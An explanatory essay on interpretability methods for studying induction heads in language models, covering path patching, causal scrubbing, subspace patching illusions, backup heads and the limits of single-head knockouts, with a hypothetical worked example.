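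The choice of donor may also affect how much compensation a researcher measures. Suppose an induction head's replacement output promotes *salt*, which is not in the original sequence. L10H7, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small, has no earlier *salt* to attend to, so it should not suppress *salt*, and it should suppress *coat* less than before. If the donor is instead *lamp river seven coat lamp river*, the replacement promotes *seven*, which is in the original sequence, so L10H7 should suppress *seven*. Both donors remove the same support for *coat*, but they would produce different downstream responses. This is a prediction from how L10H7 works, and a researcher could test it by running each donor twice, once with L10H7's output free to change and once with it frozen.

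## Intervening on paths instead of whole heads

An induction head sends the same output to the logits, the later MLPs and the later heads. Ablating the whole head changes what all of them receive, whatever value replaces the output. Path patching changes the head's output only on the path to one chosen receiver.

### How path patching works

Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace the name-copying circuit backwards from its output. It needs an original prompt, an altered prompt, a sender (the head under test) and a receiver, which can be the logits or one of the inputs to a later head. With *lamp river coat seven lamp river* as the original and *moon paper salt green moon paper* as the altered prompt, the steps are:

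1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's altered output in place and every other head held at its original output. Record what the receiver gets.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the sender restored. Give the receiver the input from step 3, let everything after it respond, and compare the prediction with the one from step 1.

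When the receiver is the logits, the researcher can read the result at the end of step 3. No later head has responded to the change, so no backup head can have hidden its effect.

The result still depends on which other components stay fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an induction head adds 3 to the logit difference between *coat* and *seven*. When the head stops contributing, a later MLP reduces this difference by 0.5 less, a copy-suppressing head reduces it by 0.7 less, and a backup head adds 0.8.

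| Held at their original outputs | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| All later heads and MLPs | 3.0 |
| All later heads | 2.5 |
| Nothing | 1.0 |

The top row is the strict direct effect, and the bottom row is the total effect that an ordinary ablation measures. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs respond, so they measured the middle row. Two researchers can therefore both report a "direct effect" and get results that differ by the effect that passes through the MLPs.

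After finding the name-movers, Wang and colleagues used those heads' queries as the receiver. They chose the queries because the values seemed only to copy names, and the keys for the correct name come too early in the sentence to contain much about the task. Patching the paths to these queries from four earlier heads, which steer the name-movers away from the repeated name, lowered the logit difference. An ordinary ablation could have shown that the four heads matter, but not that they act through the name-movers' queries.

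### The routes that make up induction

The standard account of induction makes a separate claim about each route, and path patching can test these claims one at a time.

| Route | Claim | What ablating the whole sender also changes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head to the induction head's key at position 3 | The induction head finds *coat* because position 3 holds a record that *river* came before it | The previous-token head's records at other positions, and whatever it supplies to queries, values, other heads and the logits |
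| Induction head to the logits at position 6 | The head itself raises the score of *coat* | What every later head and MLP does |
| Induction head to a later head's query at position 6 | The later head attends differently because the stream already predicts *coat* | The induction head's own support for *coat* |

Copy suppression would appear on the path into later heads. If the receiver is the query of L10H7, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small, patching should make L10H7 suppress *coat* less. The logit difference would then rise, because the induction head would still directly raise the *coat* logit.

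The induction heads in the name-copying circuit do not directly affect the prediction of *Mary*, so detecting what they do requires testing their paths into later heads.

The effects of separate paths are not always additive, because an attention score is the product of a query and a key, and one earlier head can write to both. In an appendix to *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang splits the score into four terms, in which the earlier head contributes to neither the query nor the key, only the key, only the query, or both.

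Suppose the query is 2 + 1 and the key is 1 + 3, using single invented numbers in place of vectors, where the second number in each sum comes from the earlier head. The score is 3 × 4 = 12. Removing the head's contribution to the key lowers the score to 3, a loss of 9. Removing its contribution to the query lowers the score to 8, a loss of 4. These losses add up to 13, but removing both contributions lowers the score to 2, a loss of only 10, because the term that needs both contributions, 1 × 3 = 3, is counted in each separate loss.

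Path patching also doesn't solve the problem of several heads supplying the same information. By weights alone, the previous-token head L4H11 has the strongest connection to the keys of all five top induction heads in GPT-2 small, yet removing it alone barely affects induction. Richard Zhe Wang stresses that the weights show which heads could communicate, not which ones do on a given text. Patching the route from L4H11 to those keys would measure what passes along it. But if other heads write the same information into the keys, they will continue to do so during the patch, and the effect could again be small. The researcher would have to patch the routes from all of these heads together.

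### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole explanation by replacing everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. The test works backwards from the output. It replaces each activation that should not matter with the activation from a random other input. It replaces each activation that should represent some fact about the input with one from a random input that shares that fact. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

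A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies this to a model with two attention layers, eight heads in each, and no MLPs. The researchers identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second from where they attended. They measured the loss on ordinary web text, at tokens after which induction tends to help. For each text, one randomly chosen partner text supplied all the replacement values.

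Giving the two induction heads the partner text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. An explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 increase that disappears when the induction heads get the original text only along the routes in the explanation.

In the naive explanation, the query comes only from the current token (*river*), the value only from the token to be copied (*coat*), and the key only from the previous-token head's record of the token before. The table shows the percentage recovered when the researchers restricted each input separately and all three together.

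| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. Add the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from the partner text | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. Also leave four first-layer heads fully intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. Version 2, but three of those heads always attend to the current token when forming queries | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
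| 5. Version 4, with two kinds of attention for the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

In every row, the combined figure is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate ones. For the naive explanation, for example, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. We would expect roughly this pattern if the head needs the right query, key and value at the same time.

Version 3's 91% is less impressive than it looks, because leaving four heads intact reveals little about what they do. Version 4 recovers slightly less but is more specific. Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, and since all copies have the same embedding, the result is nearly the same as attending only to the current token. Version 2 did badly partly because it combined these heads' attention patterns from one text with the tokens of another, so the heads no longer attended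 to copies. Some of its loss therefore came from this artificial combination rather than a missing route.

Version 5 handles exceptions in the previous-token head's behavior. After an apostrophe, for example, the head may skip back to the word before. The researchers classified positions as typical or atypical and took replacement attention patterns only from positions of the same type.

All three routes in the naive explanation carry useful information, but the heads also rely on several others. These results don't refute the standard account of induction, but Redwood Research take them as evidence that the circuit is more complicated than researchers had assumed. They described the experiment to some of the people behind the original work on induction heads, whose guesses at the naive score were in roughly the right range.

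The experiment cannot show whether later heads compensate for missing induction heads, because the two induction heads are in the last layer of a model without MLPs, so no head or MLP comes after them. The experiment does suggest why removing a previous-token head might do little damage. In *lamp river coat seven lamp river*, the last two tokens match the two tokens before *coat*. If the induction head can match more than one recent token, it can still use the match on *lamp* after losing the record of *river*.

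Saanum (2025) found related behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When a token had appeared several times with different successors, five induction heads generally used the preceding tokens to attend to the right successor. This evidence comes from attention patterns, but it makes matching on several tokens less likely to be a peculiarity of one small model.

### A stricter score, and a second job for one head

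Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned path patching into a general test for any set of routes. Suppose a model has two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, and each adds its output to the stream. Its output is

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The input *x* appears four times, once for each route. Giving every appearance its own label produces

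*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

To test whether *f*₁ uses what *f*₀ wrote, a researcher replaces the text in *x*₃ and keeps the original everywhere else. The first layer then sends altered output to the second layer but its original output to the end of the model.

They applied this to a model with the same architecture as the one in the scrubbing experiments, and their score is

share explained = 1 − (average change in loss when the supposedly irrelevant routes get another text) / (average change when all routes through the induction heads do)

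The change is the absolute difference in loss on each token. If an intervention raises the loss by 0.3 on one token and lowers it by 0.3 on another, the average absolute change is 0.3. The average loss is unchanged, so the explanation would get a perfect scrubbing score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also used every token in the text, including those where induction rarely helps.

On this stricter measure, the naive explanation scored 28.2%. Letting the induction heads also use what first-layer heads write about the relevant tokens raised the score to 48.6%, and letting queries and keys use three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. To find what was still missing from the explanation, the researchers looked for tokens on which the altered model did worse or better than the original.

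One of the induction heads, head 1.5, also seems to raise the scores of tokens that have already appeared and are of a kind that often recurs, such as names, regardless of what came before them. The researchers call this parroting. The three-token explanation accounted for about 76% of the change in loss on text where induction helps, but only about 46% on text where copying any earlier token helps. The baseline is lower in this comparison, which may cover only head 1.5. Adding the routes that parroting needs raised the overall score to 73.5%.

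Ablating head 1.5 would remove both induction and parroting. On repeated random tokens, a logit difference between *coat* and *seven* largely avoids this problem because both words have already appeared, but the induction gain does not avoid it. In Richard Zhe Wang's prompts, a model that spread its probability evenly over the 128 tokens in the first copy would have a loss of ln 128, or 4.85 nats. GPT-2 small's loss on the first copy was 12.61 and its gain was 12.40, so predicting this way could produce about 63% of the gain without any matching. Nobody has shown that GPT-2 small parrots random tokens this well, but a large remaining gain does not necessarily mean that induction has survived.

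### Where path-level evidence runs out

GPT-2 small has far too many routes to test one by one. In each of the model's 12 layers, a route can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives (13 × 2)¹², or about 10¹⁷, routes from a token to the logits, even without counting different positions or separating queries, keys and values. Researchers therefore test routes they already have reason to suspect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found theirs partly by inspecting attention patterns, and the largest model they tested had 1.5 billion parameters. In larger models, Crosbie and Shutova came closest to an edge-level test of induction when they left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to earlier matches.

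Like resample ablation, path patching creates combinations of activations that no text would produce. An induction head may receive a query from one text and keys from another, while an earlier head sends different outputs to different receivers.

A high score shows that a set of routes is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but the set may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority gives the right result and the remaining voters look irrelevant. On a task where GPT-2 small completes a range of numbers, such as "40-", they treated only eight of the 144 heads as important and recovered 98% of the loss. The other 136 may include heads that would do the same job if some of the eight were missing.

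Altering two routes together can also hide their effects if they cancel each other. An explanation could therefore omit both a head and the component that opposes it and still score well. Redwood Research warn about omitting only the opposing component, too. If scrubbing gives L10H7 a different text, it may stop suppressing *coat*, and the rest of the circuit will appear to do better than it does in the intact model. The score can then exceed 100%.

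Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind *Causal Scrubbing*, later described its main contribution as negative results about interpretability. He doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy ones. A commenter replied that researchers have used the method successfully on several very small models, including ones that do modular arithmetic. In another comment, the project's team admitted to being confused about how to interpret the scores. This is a good reason to use the 35% and 89% scores to compare explanations of the same model, not to measure how much of induction researchers understand.

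Even a perfectly measured direct effect does not predict what happens when the head is removed. As with the name-movers, the model may lose far less than the head contributed directly. The direct effect is the better guide to how the intact model produces its answer, while the total effect shows whether removing the heads will stop the behaviour.

### Patching part of an activation

A head's output has many dimensions, and the identity of *coat* may occupy only a few of them. Subspace patching replaces only those. For a single direction *v* of length 1, with *a* the original activation and *b* the activation from another prompt,

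patched activation = *a* + (*v* · *b* − *v* · *a*) *v*

Patching along *v* leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Researchers can find a suitable direction with distributed alignment search, which adjusts *v* by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's answer in the intended way. Geiger (2025) describes distributed alignment search, path patching and causal scrubbing in a single mathematical theory of how a simpler causal model can represent a complicated one.

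Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can succeed even if the intact model does not use the direction. Suppose an MLP's activation consists of two numbers, and later layers read only the second. The activation is (−2, 0) on the original prompt and (2, 0) on the other, so the prompts differ only in the number that later layers don't read.

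| What the researcher patches | Resulting activation | Number that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 2) | 2 |

The diagonal patch takes a difference that exists only in the first number and writes half of it into the second. It can therefore change the answer through a pathway that is dormant on both prompts, even though patching the whole activation has no effect.

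Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in practice on the name-copying task. A single direction in an MLP layer seemed to encode where the names were, even though the layer as a whole contributed almost nothing to the circuit. They argue that the illusion is likely in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because much of the layer's neuron activity has no effect on the stream. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons that write into a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect. They also found a direction in the residual stream that did encode the names' positions, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

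Researchers dispute whether "illusion" is the right word. The same arithmetic describes two opposing pathways that normally cancel. Patching the diagonal (1, 1) changes the number that later layers read by +2, patching the other diagonal, (1, −1), changes it by −2, and patching both changes nothing. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent, but find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain such a pair as part of a real mechanism. In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also cover explanations that researchers have good reason to accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

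Whichever description is better, the warning applies to anyone who wants to know what the intact model relies on. If patching an entire MLP has no effect but patching one direction in it has a large effect, the researcher should split that direction into the part that later weights map to zero and the part that they don't, then patch only the second part. In the example, this removes the effect completely. Repeating the experiment with a different kind of intervention also helps. Ahmad and colleagues altered single neurons in their true/false experiment, and found that the same later units responded when they instead applied a learned change to the model's singular values.

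A backup head responds when another head stops supplying something, whereas a dormant pathway does nothing until the researcher writes into it. A dormant pathway can make an unused direction look important, while a backup head can make patching a direction that the model uses look ineffective.

### Deleting two directions everywhere

Richard Zhe Wang also removed a subspace instead of patching it. He used the weights to find the ten directions in the residual stream that attention heads and the model's input and output matrices use most. He picked the two most strongly tied to position compared with token identity, reasoning that induction depends on position. The Pythia models do not add position vectors to the stream, so he estimated their position signal from activity on random tokens. He then set both directions to zero at the input of every layer and before the final logits.

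For comparison, he deleted the two directions along which activity in the middle of the model varied most on ordinary text, and random pairs of directions. Each entry below gives the share of the induction gain destroyed, then the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Two position-related directions | Two directions of greatest variation | Random pair (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, 1.6 | 87.4%, 7.0 | 0.2%, 0.1 |
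| GPT-2-medium | 82.5%, 3.4 | 88.5%, 7.7 | 1.3%, 0.1 |
| GPT-2-large | 81.8%, 1.3 | 86.6%, 3.4 | 0.1%, 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, 8.1 | 42.0%, 3.8 | 3.0%, 0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, 9.7 | 78.0%, 7.2 | 0.2%, 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, 8.6 | 84.5%, 8.2 | 0.2%, 0.0 |

Deleting the position-related pair destroyed between 82% and 96% of the gain in all six models, although it removed only 2 of 4,096 dimensions in the largest. Random pairs did almost nothing, so these directions clearly matter. (He left out GPT-Neo, where even random pairs destroyed 60% to 98%.)

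The damage to predictions on ordinary text makes it much harder to link the directions to induction specifically. A rise of 1.3 nats cuts the typical probability of the right token to about 27% of what it was, and a rise of 9.7 nats cuts it to about one sixteen-thousandth. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so after the deletion Pythia-2.8B is probably no better than guessing on ordinary text. A model in that state could hardly copy a random sequence, whatever the two directions normally do.

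The results for GPT-2 small and GPT-2-large are more informative because the deletion did less general damage, though it was still less selective than removing heads. In GPT-2 small, removing the community of 30 heads destroyed 94.7% of the gain, slightly more than the deletion did, and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats, about a third of the increase the deletion caused.

The deletion removes only two dimensions, but it removes them from the input to every head and MLP in the model. It could stop induction at the first step, because a previous-token head needs positional information to find the preceding token. It could also stop induction at the matching step, or disturb components involved in neither step. Setting the directions to zero also removes any constant signal they carry. Replacing their values with the average would show how much of the damage comes from losing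 that signal. Deleting the directions only from the input to the induction heads' keys, and then only from the input to the previous-token heads, would help locate the step that fails.

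## What a single-head knockout can and cannot support

Researchers draw at least five different conclusions from removing one head, but a single knockout directly tests only the second one listed below, that the model needs the head.

| Claim | What one knockout measures | What could wrongly support the claim | What could wrongly count against it | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head contributes on this input | Change in the prediction after later components have responded | Harm from the replacement value | Later components offset the loss | Direct effect, or path patching to the components that read from the head |
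| The model needs the head | Performance without it | General damage to the model | Easy prompts, or a measure with little room to move | Matched random heads, ordinary text, harder prompts |
| The head is enough by itself | Nothing directly | The head is one essential step among several | Other heads do the same job | Restoring the head alone in a corrupted run |
| The behaviour is located here | Whether performance depends on the head | The head only supplies input, or serves many behaviours | Parallel heads or backups | Removing and restoring groups, on several tasks |
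| Removing the head removes the capability | Performance on one test | The model can still do the task in another way | The score also rewards something else, such as parroting | Removing the backups too, then trying other prompts and tasks |

If a model copies just as well without a head, that head is not necessary for copying on those prompts, but it may still have contributed in the intact model.

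*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tests small open models by setting the output of the top induction head to zero and comparing the damage to copying with that from 24 random heads. The damage was 9.57 standard deviations above the random average in OPT-125M, 4.25 in Pythia-160M and 2.07 in Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not statistically significant in the GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 result means that removing the top head barely hurts copying, not that those models lack induction heads, since all the models had heads that scored at least 0.869 on prefix matching.

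The positive results also have limits. With 24 controls, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/25, or 0.04, and all three models had exactly that value. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage. The results support the claim that copying in three models depends on the head, but not that copying happens in the head.

### Causes that a knockout misses

Concluding that a head did nothing because removing it changed nothing relies on the counterfactual theory of causation. On this theory, which the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1973, one event depends causally on another if the first happens when the second does and would not have happened without it. Lewis considered this dependence sufficient but not necessary for causation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why this distinction matters for neural networks.

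Mueller borrows a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. In the first version, both rocks hit the bottle at once and it shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the shattering depends on neither throw, yet it would be odd to say that neither caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the second version, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Her throw is the cause, but without it, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. This is pre-emption, and Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples of it.

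Mueller says that in cases of pre-emption, ordinary ablation finds the first cause and misses only the backup. That is true if the backup is incomplete. If the backup compensates fully, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so ablation misses both. In the same way, stopping Suzy from throwing her rock would not have saved the bottle if Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. The name-movers in GPT-2 small come close to this case.

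True overdetermination may be rarer. Mueller notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, because components usually add to an effect and each one's share can be measured. Parallel induction heads add up in this way when measured by logit difference, but when measured by accuracy they can look overdetermined, as if either head alone were enough.

Like Heimersheim and Nanda, he advises researchers to intervene in both directions, and he recommends testing combinations of components where possible.

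An outcome can also depend on one event, and that event on an earlier one, without the outcome depending on the earlier event. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and ducking saves their life. But their survival does not depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. Likewise, researchers can't assume that removing a previous-token head must change the prediction just because it feeds an induction head whose removal does.

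### What a patching score contains

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show exactly how a head's measured effect depends on the rest of the model. They compare the two directions of activation patching. The loss from corrupting one head in a clean run is the natural indirect effect, or NIE. The gain from restoring that head in a corrupted run is the pure indirect effect, or PIE. The difference is the interaction:

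NIE = PIE + INT

The interaction is zero if the effects of the head and of everything that bypasses it are additive. Otherwise, its size depends on how much the corruption changes the head's output, how much it changes the rest of the residual stream, and how nonlinear the later layers are.

On the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, restoring only the name-mover head L9H9, with everything else still corrupted, raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting only L9H9 lowered the logit difference by just 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop. The interaction, which is the second effect minus the first, was −2.281, so L9H9 had much less effect when the rest of the model was intact.

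The induction heads in this circuit show the opposite pattern. Corrupting L5H5 had the second-largest effect of all 144 heads, but restoring it alone raised the logit difference by only 0.020. Almost all of its contribution comes from the interaction, because it passes information to later heads that also need other inputs. A researcher who tested only whether L5H5 was sufficient by itself would have dismissed it. Restoring an induction head should have a larger effect on repeated random tokens, where the head writes the answer directly.

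Which heads appear important also depends on the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues normally corrupted sentences by using three unrelated names, which removes the repetition. The two rankings of heads then correlated at 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When they only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.919, but all four induction heads in the circuit dropped out of the top 26. The swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so replacing an induction head's output with its output from that sentence removes little of what the head contributes.

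Two components can also interact, and the excess in the additivity test measures that interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it to re-examine the known backups. For three of them, L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10, the interaction with the name-movers was at most 0.02 in size, so they seem to work in parallel with the name-movers. L10H2 behaved more like a true backup. Its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name-movers were gone. L11H2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

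The effect of a whole group of heads can also reverse when other heads are removed. Removing the 26 heads in the name-copying circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit was removed, so no single figure can describe their contribution in both states.

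*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) makes a similar point about pairs, using ten heads from the same circuit, including induction heads. Pairs with the same role were mostly redundant, while a pair of early heads that work in sequence did more together than separately. The paper concludes that one number per head is not enough. Even adding up a head's interactions can mislead. If a head had an interaction of +0.5 with a backup and −0.5 with a head it depends on, its total would be zero, the same as a head with no interactions. But testing every combination is impossible, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 10⁴³ subsets.

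### When removing any one head changes nothing

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) measured how often single knockouts miss what a group knockout finds. They studied how vision-language models answer questions about colour, not induction heads. They showed the models a picture of, say, a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. They kept the examples the model answered correctly from memory and identified heads that seemed to support that answer. Then they set those heads' outputs to zero at the last position and counted how often the answer changed to the colour in the picture.

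| Model | Heads in group | Answers changed by removing the group | Changed by the most effective single head reported | Group changes that no single head could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% | 85.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% | 35.3% |

The last column is a share of the answers that changed when the whole group was removed. In Qwen-VL, that is about 124 of 145. Someone who tested these heads one at a time would have concluded that none of them matters much in Qwen-VL. In PaliGemma, the same test would have found most of the effect, because one head, L15H7, accounts for 60.3% of it.

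The last column does not show that any head changed its behaviour, although Lietzow and colleagues describe it as compensation and redundancy. An answer flips only when the other colour overtakes it. Suppose *red* leads *blue* by 3 points and 21 heads each contribute 0.5 to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2.5, and removing all 21 puts *blue* ahead, even though no head compensates for another. In their measurements, removing a single head usually lowered the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points without changing the answer, which fits this explanation.

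They also say that the heads are sufficient to restore answers from memory, but their patching results do not support this. Copying one head's activity from the memory question into a run on the picture question changed at most 2.6% of answers. Copying in the other direction changed 26.9% to 74.0%, but that replaces the activity supporting the remembered answer, so it is closer to a removal. The heads were necessary as a group, but no single head was sufficient.

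### Locating a behaviour and removing a capability

Finding a set of heads that can produce a behaviour does not establish that the behaviour is located only there. Nam and colleagues found in *Causal Head Gating* (2025) that Llama 3 models contain several sparse sets of heads that are each sufficient for the same task. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds that the heads that can recover a behaviour may not be the ones whose removal stops it. Backups can preserve the behaviour after the first set is removed, while removing a different set may stop it by damaging components that many tasks share. Several of the search methods compared in that paper found heads with strong removal effects but scored below zero once the measure accounted for whether the damage was specific to the task.

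Claims about a capability also depend on how many heads the researcher removes. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing the outputs of all induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance on artificial sequences. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse but stayed above chance. Backup heads, a different mechanism, or heads just below the cut-off for induction heads could account for its remaining performance.

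A capability may survive in a form that the test does not measure. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish ordinary induction heads, which copy tokens, from "concept" induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it exactly. On random tokens, which have no meaning to paraphrase, removing the same heads would look like a complete loss of copying. A researcher could conclude from that test that the model had lost verbatim copying, but not that it could no longer reproduce what it had read in any form.

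### Suppressing induction during training

Researchers can also study what induction heads are for by making them less likely to form during training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same data. For one of them, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the text. In *lamp river coat seven lamp river coat*, for example, they would ignore the loss on the second *river* and the second *coat*, because *lamp river* and *river coat* have occurred before. This excluded 31.7% of tokens and removed most of the reward for induction.

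By the end of training, the model with induction discouraged had 66% lower accuracy at repeating random sequences than the ordinary model. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of its ten best-matching heads lowered the score of the token they should have copied. The reduction in training data does not explain these differences. Şahin and colleagues also trained a third model, for which they ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it reached 93.5% on random repetition, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with induction discouraged.

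They then tested both models on 34 tasks that require inferring a rule from five examples and producing an answer, such as a country's capital. The model with induction discouraged averaged 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the examples never contained the right answer, the model with induction discouraged scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Part of the ordinary model's usual score therefore came from copying answers out of the examples. On tasks where the answer is always in the prompt, the model with induction discouraged was generally worse.

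These results are good evidence against the idea that a model must develop strong induction heads before it can learn from examples in other ways. The accuracies are low, though, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind. Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in two further runs and in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Some prefix matching also remained, so they did not test a model without any induction.

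A knockout removes a head from a finished model whose other components developed alongside it and had no chance to adjust their weights. Changing the training loss gives the whole model thousands of steps to find other solutions. A model trained with the ordinary loss could therefore rely heavily on its induction heads for a task that a model trained with the changed loss learned to do without them. So a large drop in performance after a knockout does not show that the task could only have been learned with induction heads.

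*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) trains models with a dedicated copying component from the start. On repeated sequences with a total length of 128 tokens, these models copied better than ordinary models of the same size and had 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15. The dedicated component had taken over copying work, so this result does not show that the 13 to 15 heads in the ordinary models do nothing.

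### A worked case: the head that costs 4%

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher gives a model random sequences of 128 tokens, each followed by a copy. The loss is 12.40 nats on the original and 0.40 on the copy, so the induction gain is 12.00 nats. She then replaces the top induction head's output with its average output on ordinary text. The loss on the copy rises to 0.88, reducing the gain by 0.48 nats, or 4%.

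She first checks whether 4% is really small. The typical probability of the right token has fallen from 67% to 41%, so the model copies much less reliably. She then removes 24 random heads from the same and adjacent layers, one at a time. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* leaves high-ranking induction heads out of its controls, and she does the same. No single removal reduces the gain by more than 0.5%. Removing the top head raises the loss on ordinary text by only 0.01. When she replaces that head's output with outputs from sequences without a repeat, instead of averages, the gain falls by 5%. The damage is therefore fairly specific to copying and does not depend much on the replacement.

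Next she measures the logit difference between the right token and another token from the first copy, which largely keeps parroting out of the result. The difference is 10.0 in the intact model. The head's direct effect is 2.0, but removing the head lowers the difference by only 1.2. The other 0.8 is self-repair: 0.2 from normalisation, 0.3 from a later head that suppresses the right token less, and 0.3 from small increases in other heads.

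She tests whether the head is enough by itself by running the model on sequences whose first copy contains unrelated tokens, so there is nothing to match. Restoring the head's original output raises the logit difference from 0 to 1.8, but the correct token rarely ranks first, so the head cannot reliably produce the answer alone.

She then removes the top five induction heads together, uses conditional co-ablation to search for later heads whose effect has grown, and finds two. Starting with the whole group is safer, although starting with one dominant component can work almost as well. In the true/false experiment on Qwen by Ahmad and colleagues, at most eight of ten backup units responded to altering both core neurons, while seven responded to altering only the stronger one.

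| Heads removed | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Top head | 1.2 |
| Top five, one at a time, added up | 3.8 |
| Top five together | 4.0 |
| The two later heads together | 0.2 |
| All seven together | 5.2 |

The top five heads look almost independent, since their joint loss is close to the sum of their separate losses, but there could still be backups outside the group. A backup that responds in proportion to what is missing would repair each single removal a little and the joint removal a lot, so the losses would still add up. The last row provides the evidence for backup, because its loss is 1.0 greater than 4.0 plus 0.2. The direct effect of the two later heads also rises from 0.2 to 1.3 when the top five are missing. Freezing the later heads at their original outputs lowers the logit difference by a further 1.0, so most of that rise helps preserve copying.

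With all seven heads knocked out, 4.8 of the original 10.0 remains, so she has not found everything that supports copying. She has also tested only random tokens, so she can't say whether the model would still copy a name in a story, paraphrase a sentence or learn a task from examples.

Her results support this conclusion: "On repeated random sequences, this head directly supplies about a fifth of the model's preference for the right token. The model can often copy without it, but less reliably. When we remove only this head, later components offset about 40% of its direct contribution. Four other induction heads work largely in parallel with it, and at least two later heads contribute more when all five are missing. Nearly half of the preference remains when we remove all seven, so we have not found the whole mechanism or shown that removing these heads stops the model from copying."
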